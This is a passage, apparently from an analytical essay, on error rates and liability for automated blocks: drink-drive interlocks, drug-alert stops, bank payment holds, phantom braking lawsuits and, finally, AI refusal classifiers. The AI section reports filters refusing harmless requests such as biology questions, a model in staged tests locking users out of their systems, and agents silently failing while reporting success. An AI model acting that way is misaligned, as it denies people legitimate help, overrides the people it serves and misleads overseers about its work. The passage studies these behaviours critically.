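Mouthwash and some foods can cause false readings above 0.02 for several minutes by leaving alcohol in the mouth, even though almost none has reached the blood. This "mouth alcohol" usually fades within about 15 minutes, which is why police testers commonly wait that long before taking a reading that will count in court. A sober driver can therefore normally rinse, wait and pass. However, the false reading may stay in the device's log, and in some states a recorded failure can add months to the time that the driver must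 keep the interlock.

A low limit makes more sense for convicted drunk drivers than for everyone, because more of them will have been drinking. Suppose an offender tries to drive drunk on one start in 100 instead of one in 1,800. With the same 99.9% accuracy, about 91% of blocks would be right, compared with 36% for the general public. The conviction also helps the state justify making the offender accept wrongful blocks, which it could not easily justify to a sober driver with no such conviction.

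The success of interlocks is weak evidence that a universal system would work equally well, because interlocks can require a deep breath directly into a tube and their users know to allow time for a retest.

### A block on two dangerous drugs

Hospital software often warns doctors about a prescription and then lets them continue. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. This problem is usually called alert fatigue, in which people who see many needless warnings stop reading them.

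Dismissing an alert is often the right decision. In a study of outpatient alerts that Karen Nanji and colleagues published in 2014, clinicians dismissed about 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged roughly half of a sample of those dismissals appropriate. A hospital can try to reduce inappropriate dismissals by showing fewer alerts or by making the important ones harder to dismiss.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested the second approach in a randomized trial published in 2010. They studied warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can lead to serious bleeding by strengthening warfarin's effect. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to a control group that followed usual practice or to a group whose software blocked orders combining the two drugs. They called the block a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians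 who still wanted the combination could arrange it through the pharmacy.

With the block, clinicians gave up the order, meaning they did not enter it again within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group. The same research group also tested a softer alert, which made clinicians respond before they could prescribe warfarin with certain painkillers. About a quarter gave up the order, no better than with the ordinary commercial warning.

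But the near hard stop delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007, because of these delays.

Whether stopping it was right depends on how harmful the delays were compared with the drug combinations the block prevented. If the blocked group had behaved like the control group, its clinicians would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111. By that estimate, the block prevented about 85 dangerous combinations, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. It did more good than harm if the average delay was less than 21 times as harmful as the average combination.

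Most patients who take both drugs do not bleed seriously, especially if doctors monitor their clotting and adjust the dose. If one combination in 50 would have led to a serious bleed, the block prevented fewer than two bleeds and delayed four urgent treatments. If one in ten would have, it prevented eight or nine. The trial was too small to measure bleeding, so it cannot show which rate is closer to the truth.

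The investigators could see both errors because they were following the patients. A hospital that installed the same block without a trial might have recorded only its 57% success rate. Someone would still have noticed a patient's late antibiotic, but might have blamed the pharmacy or the doctor rather than the block.

The software might have kept most of the benefit and avoided most of the harm by letting a doctor give the first dose in an emergency, then requiring a pharmacist's approval for the second. Four delays are too few to show how well that would work, but they suggest that the problem was how long it took clinicians to get past the block, rather than the decision to block this pair of drugs.

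Newer trials give little reason to think that restricting clinicians generally helps. In a study published in 2019, Jason Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians in New York to software that let them open either one patient's record at a time or up to four. The restriction was meant to stop clinicians from entering orders for the wrong patient, but both groups made such errors at about the same rate, roughly 90 per 100,000 ordering sessions. One reason may be that clinicians who could open several records usually had only one open.

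A 2023 trial by Perry Wilson and colleagues tested an alert for hospital patients with sudden kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse. The alert, which named the drugs, raised the share of patients whose doctors stopped at least one of them within a day from 56% to 61%, but did not clearly improve outcomes overall. Changing a prescription is only useful if it helps the patient, so the 57% in Strom's trial should be read with the same caution, even though it looks impressive beside the dismissal rates for softer alerts.

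### When a bank holds a payment

Banks have long refused card payments that look fraudulent. Authorised push payment fraud is harder to stop because the customer wants to send the money. For example, a caller claiming to be from the police persuades the victim to move savings to a "safe account". If the bank's software holds the transfer, the victim may dispute the hold.

Until 2024, British banks that had joined a voluntary code refunded many of these victims, but outcomes varied a lot between banks. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most of them. The rule covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities who pay another UK account through Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday transfers. The Bank of England applies a similar rule to CHAPS, which handles larger transfers. The sending and receiving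 firms each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They may deduct an excess of up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. Neither exception applies to customers whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud.

Later that month the government gave banks more time to look into suspicious payments. A bank normally has to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. It can now wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect somebody has tricked the customer. It must tell the customer about the delay, give its reasons unless the law forbids it, and say what information it needs. It also has to cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because the payment is late.

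Four business days can be a long time to delay a genuine payment. A buyer who misses the completion date for a house may face a bill from the seller, which the bank might have to cover. But the bank won't pay for the buyer's hotel that night, or compensate a car buyer if the seller sells the car to someone else during the delay.

### Does liability for misses lead to too many blocks?

A bank that must repay victims but loses little by delaying honest customers seems to have a strong incentive to delay too many payments. We can use the cost rule to tell when this is true.

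Let the bank bear a share b of the harm from a missed fraud and a share s of the harm from a wrongful delay. The threshold that suits the bank is then

p = sC / (bB + sC).

The threshold that is best for everyone together is still C/(B + C), and the bank's threshold equals it when s = b. If s is smaller than b, the bank's threshold is too low and it blocks too much, while if s is larger, it blocks too little. A sending bank that bears half of the fraud losses will therefore block too much only if it bears less than half of the harm from its wrongful delays.

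Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a genuine £1,000 payment does £40 of harm, including £5 to the bank in staff time and lost goodwill. Overall, holding a payment does more good than harm only if the chance of fraud is above about 4%. If the bank bears £500 of the loss from a fraud, its own threshold is 5/505, or about 1%. The bank therefore gains by holding payments with a 2% chance of fraud, even though 49 in 50 of them are genuine and the delays do more harm than good overall.

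Liability for misses can still be an improvement. If the same bank had previously borne only 5% of the fraud losses, through damage to its reputation, its threshold would have been about 9%, and it would have let through many payments it should have held. Under the new rule, it holds too many. In this example, the harm would be smallest if the bank also had to bear half the cost of its wrongful delays, which would bring its threshold back to 4%.

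The £85,000 cap changes the result for large payments. A bank that misses a £400,000 fraud pays at most £42,500, less than 11% of the loss. If it still bears 12.5% of the harm from delays, it would block slightly too few payments. So the incentive to over-block should be strongest for ordinary payments of a few hundred or a few thousand pounds, and weaker for the house purchases that attract the most sympathy.

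Banks also have reasons not to hold payments. Each held payment may require a telephone call, and a customer whose payments keep stopping can move to another bank. A warning is also cheaper than a delay. If a customer ignores a specific, well-timed warning, the bank may be able to argue that the customer was grossly negligent, though the regulator set a high standard for that.

The claim is therefore plausible, but it depends on costs that banks know and outsiders mostly do not. The figures that regulators and banks regularly publish measure missed fraud better than they measure wrongly delayed payments. In the regulator's early results, firms returned well over 80% of the money lost in claims the rule covered. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, counted about a fifth fewer cases of this kind of fraud in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule was in force for less than three months of 2024.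 Neither figure shows how many genuine payments banks delayed.

Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks for free, cannot by themselves show how often banks wrongly block payments. Like owners' reports of phantom braking, they come without a total to compare them with. Someone who has lost £20,000 also has a stronger reason to complain than someone whose payment arrives a day late, so the ombudsman's fraud cases will tend to represent missed frauds better than wrongful blocks.

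A proper test would compare banks before and after October 2024. For every 1,000 payments it held, each bank could report how many customers confirmed and did not later dispute, how many they abandoned, and how long it delayed the genuine ones. If the share of held payments that were genuine rose sharply for amounts under the cap and stayed flat for larger ones, that would be good evidence that liability caused the extra blocks. Even then, an abandoned payment may be a prevented fraud or an honest purchase that fell through.

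Carmakers have the opposite incentive. Most people who buy a car with an alcohol sensor are sober, and they will complain to the maker if the sensor strands them. A pedestrian hit by a drunk driver is usually not the maker's customer. Without regulation, carmakers would probably block too few drunk drivers. A federal standard that tested only whether the sensor catches drunk drivers could lead them to block too many sober ones, so NHTSA is right that the tests also need to cover false positives.

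### Who can lift the block?

| Block | Who can lift it | How long a wrongful block lasts | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered interlock | The driver, by passing a retest; sometimes a service centre | Usually minutes, but days if the device locks | The driver, who normally also pays for the device |
| Impaired-driving system in new cars | Undecided | Undecided | The driver and anyone waiting for them |
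| Near hard stop on two drugs | The doctor, with the pharmacy's help | As long as it takes to arrange | The patient |
| Delayed UK bank payment | The bank, after checking with the customer | Up to the end of the fourth business day | The customer, apart from interest and charges |

The person harmed by a block often cannot lift it. A hospital patient may not know that software has stopped an order, and depends on a busy doctor to pursue it. A bank customer does know, but the bank decides when to release the money, and its staff have a reason to keep asking questions because the bank may have to pay if it releases the money too soon.

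A human reviewer helps only if they know something the machine doesn't. A pharmacist can ask why a patient needs the antibiotic today. Bank staff can ask who told the customer to send the money, although fraudsters coach their victims to lie about that. A call centre for stranded drivers would have much less to go on, because an agent can't test a driver's breath over the phone. A second sensor, or a retest after 15 minutes, would probably help more.

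Faster review also lowers the best threshold. If a bank could clear a genuine payment in ten minutes instead of four days, C might fall from £40 to £4, and the best threshold for a £1,000 payment would drop from about 4% to 0.4%. The bank could then stop more frauds while doing less harm to each honest customer whose payment it held. But it would also hold many more payments, and it could keep reviews to ten minutes only if it had enough people to answer the calls.

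## Who pays for a wrongful override, and who has to prove it?

A customer whose bank holds a payment knows which company to complain to, but after a phantom-braking crash, the bill may go to the driver behind. When Joanna Peyrache's Peugeot stopped on the A40 in April 2025, the driver following her ran into it, and that driver's insurer paid. Ms Peyrache told The Connexion that her own insurer cared only that another car had hit hers. She says the gendarmes wanted a technical appraisal, but it did not happen because nobody had died. The insurers therefore settled the claim without finding out whether her car had braked by itself.

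### The presumption against the driver behind

The French highway code requires drivers to stay at least two seconds behind the car in front. Under the agreement that French insurers use to settle most claims for vehicle damage, a driver who runs into the car ahead in the same lane normally bears full responsibility. Many American states presume that the rear driver was negligent, but that driver can try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the car in front stopped in an unexpected place.

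The presumption makes sense for most crashes, because the car in front might have to brake for a child whom the driver behind can't see. It also fits the physics. Suppose a car doing 120 km/h brakes at 7.5 m/s², and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car stops with about 17 metres to spare if it was following two seconds behind, but hits the first car at a closing speed of about 40 km/h if it was only one second behind.

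A following driver's mistake doesn't rule out a fault in the car ahead. If the driver was only one second behind, the crash wouldn't have happened without both the short gap and the needless stop, yet the presumption that the following driver is at fault puts the whole cost on that driver. The manufacturer pays nothing, and the insurer records the crash as another case of following too closely.

The rear driver's insurer could try to recover its money from the manufacturer, but this is rarely worthwhile for a single crash. In an invented example, the insurer paid €15,000, an expert would charge €6,000 to examine the braking system, and the chance of proving a defect is 20%. The expected recovery is €3,000, half the expert's fee. If the insurer had paid 200 such claims involving one model, €3 million would be at stake, and the expert would be worth hiring. Insurers could find such models by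 recording every claim in which the driver in front says the car braked by itself.

When no other vehicle is involved, the driver of the braking car may take the blame instead. Marie-Christine Pereira says her Ford Focus stopped abruptly on a French motorway in August 2025 and veered towards the safety barrier. She told The Connexion that her insurer held her responsible. If both women are right about their cars, insurers blamed one driver and not the other for the same kind of error, depending on whether another vehicle was close behind.

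### Ways to sue a manufacturer

Anyone who wants a carmaker to pay can argue that the car's design is defective. Florida's courts use two tests for design defects, which Tesla (2025) set out in a court filing. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

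The consumer-expectation test seems to help victims of wrongful braking, since nobody expects a car to stop on an empty motorway. Many people also don't expect a car with AEB to hit a parked lorry, so a court that used only this test could find a car defective for braking wrongly or for failing to brake, without considering how reducing one error would affect the other.

The risk-utility test is closer to the cost rule. An owner who complains of wrongful stops has to show that another design would have caused fewer of them without missing too many emergencies. The victim of a missed intervention has to show that a more sensitive design would not have caused too many wrongful stops.

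A victim can also claim that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. Warnings do little to prevent harm from wrongful braking, because the person who most needs one is in the car behind and is unlikely to see it. A negligence claim depends on whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. A warranty claim relies on a promise, which the law may imply, that the car is fit for ordinary use. Owners can often bring warranty and consumer-protection claims even if they haven't crashed, and most American class actions over wrongful braking rely on these claims.

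### Owners who sue over wrongful braking

A class action lets many owners sue together and share the cost of experts. Before certifying a class that seeks damages, a federal court must find that the important questions common to the members' claims outweigh the individual ones. Software complicates this finding, because cars built with identical brakes may no longer behave alike.

A trial judge certified classes of Nissan owners in ten states in a brake defect case, but the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit vacated that decision in November 2024. It sent the case back for further proceedings, in which the owners might offer new evidence (Stempel, 2024, *Nissan Persuades US Court to Decertify Brake Defect Class Actions*). The court also held that expert evidence must pass the usual admissibility test at the class certification stage. Public Citizen's *On Daubert and Class Certification*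 criticises the court for barely explaining that holding.

*Appeals court finds a district court shouldn't have certified an automatic emergency braking lawsuit* reports that Nissan's expert had testified that rates of brake-related warranty claims varied widely by model and software update. That weakens the case for a class action, because class members may have had different defects or none. But it could help an individual owner of an early model. If newer software causes less false braking and prevents as many crashes, a better design was evidently possible, though the owner would still have to show that Nissan could have used it earlier.

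At the hearing, one judge wondered whether technology updates might hinder class actions, according to Law360's *In re Nissan North America, Inc. Litigation*. One answer would be a subclass for each software version. But in June 2025 the full Sixth Circuit vacated an order certifying numerous state subclasses of General Motors owners with transmission complaints, a ruling that made such cases harder to bring, according to Inside Class Actions (2025). Nissan and its drivers reached a settlement in principle in October 2025, so no jury decided whether the brakes were defective.

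Honda's case did reach a jury. In its *Order re: Plaintiffs' Motion to Certify Class* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California allowed classes in eight states, partly because the alleged defect was in software common to all the cars. The owners' expert cited a Honda specification stating that "any false positives are considered unacceptable" and argued that the car should never brake hard unless a collision was imminent.

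"Never" is too strict as a legal standard. Under the cost rule, a car that had to be certain before braking would hardly ever brake. Courts should also be careful about treating an engineering target as a promise, since manufacturers might respond by writing less ambitious ones.

The owners wanted compensation for having paid too much for their cars. To calculate how much the defect lowered a car's value, their experts designed a survey that would ask people to choose between cars with different features and prices. This method can support a claim for damages even if no car has crashed, but it measures only what buyers would pay to avoid the defect, so it includes the risk to the driver behind only to the extent that buyers care about it.

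By the trial in March 2026, the classes covered only California and New York. Honda argued that an imperfect system can still prevent collisions and that its manuals listed the limitations. The jury rejected claims that Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026) describes as contract claims, but it could not agree on a claim under a California consumer-protection law. Four months later, Honda offered new braking software for the same models, but American rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that a product was defective.

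In November 2025, a judge allowed part of another proposed class action against Honda to proceed. Field (2025), in *Honda Must Face Lawsuit Over Alleged Brake Defects*, reports that the judge found that drivers who leased a car had not had full access to the manual. Tesla owners filed a proposed class action in California in 2022 over phantom braking. Subaru faces a newer suit over the EyeSight system in its 2022 to 2026 models, whose owners allege that the cars brake for no reason and also fail to react in real emergencies (NTD, *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). If the owners can prove both, Subaru will find it hard to defend the wrongful stops as a necessary tradeoff for catching more emergencies.

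In France, eleven drivers of cars from several makes have filed a complaint for endangering others. Caradisiac's *Freinage fantôme* (2026) calls it a group action before the court in Aix-en-Provence, which would normally mean a civil claim, but endangerment is a crime. A conviction generally requires proof that someone deliberately breached a specific safety duty, which will be difficult if the cars met the approval rules. A criminal investigation would still help the drivers greatly, because the authorities could order the technical examination that Ms Peyrache never got. The drivers' lawyer wants to identify everyone who may be responsible, including the suppliers of the braking systems.

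### Victims who sue over missed braking

The best-known American verdict concerns a Tesla that did not brake. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He had pressed the accelerator, raising the car's speed from Autopilot's limit of 45 mph to 62 mph (100 km/h), when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

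The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida states that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car did not brake or warn Mr McGee about any of them. In the three months he had owned it, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often regained access by pulling over, shifting into Park and driving on.

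Tesla argued that Mr McGee alone had caused the crash. According to Carrier Management, Judge Beth Bloom replied that his admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, especially since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. In August 2025 a jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault. Its share of the compensation was $42.3 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

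Tesla then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, citing in part the danger of wrongful braking. It wrote that carmakers in 2019 limited automatic emergency braking to vehicles ahead in the same lane because cars that braked for other objects would also brake for "phantom threats". It said its car had detected the Tahoe only in "shadow mode", in which the software collects data but cannot brake or steer, and that no car of that year could have prevented the crash.

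This is a reasonable use of the cost rule. A brake sensitive enough to save Ms Benavides Leon might have endangered other people, and Tesla said the plaintiffs' experts did not dispute this. One of them had never firmly concluded that automatic emergency braking should have activated. But in its argument, Tesla did not estimate how many wrongful stops the more sensitive brake would have caused, although shadow mode is a good way to count them.

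Tesla also argued, less convincingly, that a car should not stop when its driver is pressing the accelerator. Both sides agreed that Mr McGee had pressed it no more than 20% of the way, but disputed whether that had disabled AEB. UN Regulation 152 requires a conscious choice to override the brakes, and a man feeling around for his phone had presumably not made one.

A comment published by Marquette University Law School suggests that jurors faulted Tesla for not restricting Autopilot to suitable roads and not monitoring drivers better. They may not have blamed the brakes, so the verdict is weak evidence about how juries weigh a failure to brake against wrongful braking.

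Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups urged the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt non-standard features.

Other victims argue that a vehicle should have had AEB. In 2020 a Daimler Cascadia truck without it hit a stopped car at 55 mph (89 km/h), killing Lupe Ortiz and her passenger. A trial judge dismissed the family's case because an attentive truck driver could have avoided the crash. An appeals court revived it, according to *California Court of Appeal Rules Against Manufacturer on ADAS Claim* (2025) by Bowman and Brooke, a law firm that defends manufacturers. The court held that drivers foreseeably fail to brake, so a jury could find that the missing system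 was one cause of the deaths. It also held that Daimler must take reasonable care when choosing whether to install the system, but did not decide that the company should have installed it.

The missing option was Detroit Assurance, the same family of systems that NHTSA is investigating for wrongful braking. Daimler may have to defend leaving the system out of some trucks and how it works in others. Both criticisms could be right. If the system does more good than harm but brakes wrongly more often than it needs to, Daimler should install it and improve it.

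### Do courts treat the two errors alike?

If courts make carmakers pay for a larger share of the harm when a car wrongly fails to brake than when it wrongly brakes, carmakers have a reason to design cars that brake too often. Banks may have a similar reason to intervene too often in suspicious payments.

The Benavides verdict would cost Tesla as much as about 8,700 average rear-end crashes, at the $28,000 a crash estimated earlier from NHTSA's figures. The Honda jury awarded owners nothing. The Tesla case involved a death, and punitive damages made up more than four fifths of the bill, whereas the Honda case was a claim of overpayment, so the difference doesn't show that courts care more about missed interventions than about wrongful ones. The jury awards over the 737 MAX show that a maker can also pay a great deal when its machine wrongly acts and kills people.

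A few verdicts are also weak evidence of how much of the harm carmakers pay for on average. In most crashes that automatic emergency braking fails to prevent, the inattentive driver's insurer pays and nobody sues the carmaker. Carmakers probably pay for a small share of the harm from both wrongful braking and failures to brake, and nobody seems to have measured which share is smaller.

Missed and wrongful interventions differ more clearly in what has to be proved. After a missed intervention, the wreck is evidence that the danger was real, and the dispute is about whether the machine should have prevented the crash. After a wrongful one, the driver has to prove that the road was empty and that nobody pressed the brake. But the victim of a missed intervention nearly always faces the defence that a human driver was to blame, whereas a driver whose car stops for no reason may have done nothing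 wrong.

If a carmaker paid for the same share of the harm from wrongful overrides as from failures to intervene, it would have no reason to favour one error over the other. So it isn't necessarily a problem if carmakers face liability wherever they set the threshold, as they sometimes complain they do.

Tesla's warning that liability discourages safety features is stronger when applied to the decision to offer AEB at all. If a company had to pay for emergencies its AEB missed, but paid nothing for the same crashes in cars without AEB, it could save money by leaving the system out. Claims like the Ortiz family's weaken that incentive, and a law that requires AEB on every new car removes it.

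### Who has the data?

Ms Peyrache remembers her car losing speed over three seconds. Stopping from 120 km/h in that time would require a deceleration of 11 m/s², more than ordinary tyres usually manage, so the stop probably took longer. In a question to the French government, the MP Romain Daubié gave her speed as 130 km/h. People are bad at judging speed and time in an emergency, and a recording would show both.

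Daubié complains in *Rupture d'égalité relatif au mode de preuve des freinages fantômes* that owners cannot get that kind of evidence themselves. Manufacturers usually lock the data behind their own software tools. Owners need an independent technical report to prove a defect, and they have to go to court to get one unless the manufacturer cooperates.

New cars in the EU have had to carry a crash recorder since July 2024, but it is usually triggered only when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A car braking at 7.5 m/s² loses only about 4 km/h in that time, so a wrongful stop without a collision would not trigger it. Lionel Cohen, who says his new Cupra twice stopped on a motorway, reported that nobody found a fault or a recorded event in the car. This is only weak evidence against him, because a car that brakes for a shadow may have no malfunction to record.

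Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, including cars, a right to data that the manufacturer can readily obtain. This should help with some of Mr Daubié's complaint, but a manufacturer can't hand over camera images that the car never saved.

American plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents during a lawsuit, but the public may never see them. The judge in the Honda case sealed most of the exhibits at issue, and the published order blacks out the expert's definition of "hard braking". Another owner with a similar complaint would have to seek the evidence again. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs accused Tesla of mishandling crash data. Tesla says that the judge found no bad faith, but that the accusation still unfairly influenced the jury. Storing crash data automatically in a form that both sides can read would prevent many such disputes.

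### The new European rules

Since 1985 a European directive has made manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they were not negligent. Another French MP, Cordier (2025), was therefore too pessimistic in telling the government, in *Dysfonctionnement des systèmes d'assistance avancée à la conduite*, that manufacturers could not be legally liable until Europe had specific rules. However, victims must prove the defect and show that it caused their injury.

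The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older cars generally remain under the old rules, even if they crash years later, so the new directive will not help Ms Peyrache.

The directive expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by its update or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the car. It can no longer use that defence for software still under its control.

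Suppose a car covered by the directive stops on a clear motorway and a passenger in the car behind is hurt. The passenger must first give the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as dashcam video or reports of similar stops by the same model. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the car was defective.

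The court must also presume a defect if the passenger shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use. A sudden stop on a clear road seems to be such a malfunction, but the passenger still has to show that the road was clear and that the driver did not brake. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the passenger may only need to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with data showing that the driver braked.

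The rear driver's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes the passenger, though the manufacturer might recover part of the money from that driver. If the rear driver was also hurt and claimed compensation, the court could reduce the award because they were following too closely. Insurers that have paid victims can take over the victims' claims, which gives insurers a better chance of recovering money from manufacturers than they have now.

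The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to most private property, but not damage to the defective product itself. An owner who was merely frightened, or who wants a refund for a car that brakes wrongly, must rely on other laws.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, one factor they must consider is whether a safety product failed to prevent the damage it was meant to prevent. This factor fits missed braking much better than wrongful braking. The presumption about obvious malfunctions fits wrongful braking better, because a manufacturer can often say that a missed emergency was beyond the system's known limits. Victims of either error should therefore find it easier to sue, but courts will still have to decide how many wrongful stops are acceptable to prevent more crashes.

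### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the human in a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company that built it.

If Ms Pereira's account is right, her experience fits the idea well, because her car braked and her insurer blamed her. The Connexion also mentions a French driver convicted of involuntary manslaughter after a sudden motorway stop killed a passenger. If the car braked by itself, that example is much more serious, but the newspaper doesn't say what the court learned about the braking system.

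The Lyon crash fits only partly, because the insurers held the driver of another car responsible. That driver couldn't control the Peugeot's brakes but could control the distance to it, so it would be fair for them to pay part of the cost if they followed too closely. If the Peugeot braked for no reason, it was unfair for their insurer to pay all of it.

Mr McGee is a poor example, because he deserved much of the blame. He could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) away if he had looked up. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* suggests that the victims in earlier Autopilot cases were not third parties. A jury may find it easier to blame a driver for his own injuries than to leave a bystander's family with a claim against only the driver. In this case the jury divided the blame,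 which is probably right when both a driver and a company could have prevented a death.

In the Ortiz case, the trial judge in effect put all the responsibility on the truck driver, but the appeals court let a jury consider Daimler's part. Courts can therefore consider more than the driver's responsibility when somebody pays for lawyers and experts. The driver seems most likely to be left with the blame after an ordinary crash, when an insurer applies a standard rule and nobody examines the car.

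## How often do AI systems block people wrongly?

When software refuses a request, deletes a post or suspends a courier, the only record often belongs to the company that did the blocking, whereas a crash at least leaves a damaged car to examine. Companies publish some error rates, but these are easy to misread because they have different denominators.

### Where AI already blocks people

Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to refuse harmful requests. Many also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. A classifier may stop the exchange or pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic runs these checks on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Social media companies use AI to remove posts and close accounts, and delivery and taxi apps use it to flag workers for suspension.

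There is much less evidence about software agents that are allowed to stop a colleague's work. Many companies require a code change to pass automated checks before it takes effect, and an AI reviewer can be one of those checks. But according to GitHub's documentation in 2025, its Copilot reviewer only left comments, which could not block a change. Office agents that veto a colleague's purchase are still mostly proposals, and nobody seems to have published an error rate for one.

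Agents have also blocked people without any such authority, at least in tests. Anthropic's 2025 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Opus 4 describes staged scenarios in which users were doing something seriously wrong and the model had instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the users out of their computer systems.

### One model, many error rates

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners may use, but adds filters for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy its abilities into rival models. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that when a filter flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told.

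Published figures for how often Fable 5 blocked or rerouted requests in June range from 0.01% to nearly 100%. The lowest figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The launch announcement counts sessions in which a filter acted. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, used harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports results from the usual tests run by outside evaluators, including the firm Vals AI.

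| Source | What was counted | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, sent directly to the model | 0.01% |
| Anthropic | The same kind of prompts on its website, claude.ai | 0.49% |
| Anthropic | Sessions with any rerouted request, harmful or harmless | Under 5% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents | Tasks | About 35% |
| Small independent test | 120 harmless academic questions | 36% (43 questions) |
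| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures can all be correct. Anthropic's test counts prompts that the model "declined to engage with", so a question that Opus 4.8 answered presumably doesn't count as refused. The session figure includes such questions, but it also includes requests that the filters correctly stopped.

The averages also don't show who gets blocked. If the filters interrupted 5% of sessions at random, someone with one session a day would see about 18 interruptions a year, but in practice a web designer might see none and a biology teacher might see one almost every day. In the independent test, the filters blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, whereas Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the set. The overall figure of 36% therefore depends heavily on how many biology questions the tester included. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic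 Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a repost of an article in The Register, describes a scientist who models diseases and whose greeting was blocked.

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a filter wrongly stops one step in 200, independently each time, a person who asks a single question will rarely be stopped, but an agent that needs 100 steps has a 39% chance of at least one wrongful stop. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that a person can rephrase a refused question, while an agent may fail silently and report that it has finished.

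### Which of the blocks were mistakes?

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries, then retrained it to distinguish everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, from research that could help someone make a weapon. In its tests, the 7 August update cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%.

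If the new filter still generally catches the harmful and ambiguous requests it is meant to catch, as Anthropic says, then roughly 85% of the earlier biology blocks stopped requests that Anthropic now thinks the model should answer. In the illustrative braking example, 91% of stops were wrongful. The share is high here for a similar reason, because few people who ask about biology want to hurt anyone.

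Many of the remaining blocks would seem wrongful to the people blocked. In August, Fable 5 still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, although most people who ask about these subjects professionally are presumably honest. Anthropic classes such requests as "dual-use" and blocks them deliberately, so it doesn't count them as false positives. Lees and Lee's distinction applies because the filter has detected a real hazard, but the person it blocks knows there is no danger.

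*Blind Refusal* (2026) raises a different problem with the definition. Most tests count a refusal as wrong only if the request is harmless, but people sometimes want help getting around an unjust or absurd rule. The paper argues that models refuse these requests without considering whether the rule should be enforced. Reasonable judges could disagree about many of these cases, as the engineers did about Betschinske and Peters's braking recordings.

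Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, compares how often Anthropic's models block defensive programming, such as fixing a known security flaw. Fable 5.1 blocked much less of it than Fable 5 did, but more than the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive, so the comparison also depends on that model's judgement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

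### Stricter models and better models

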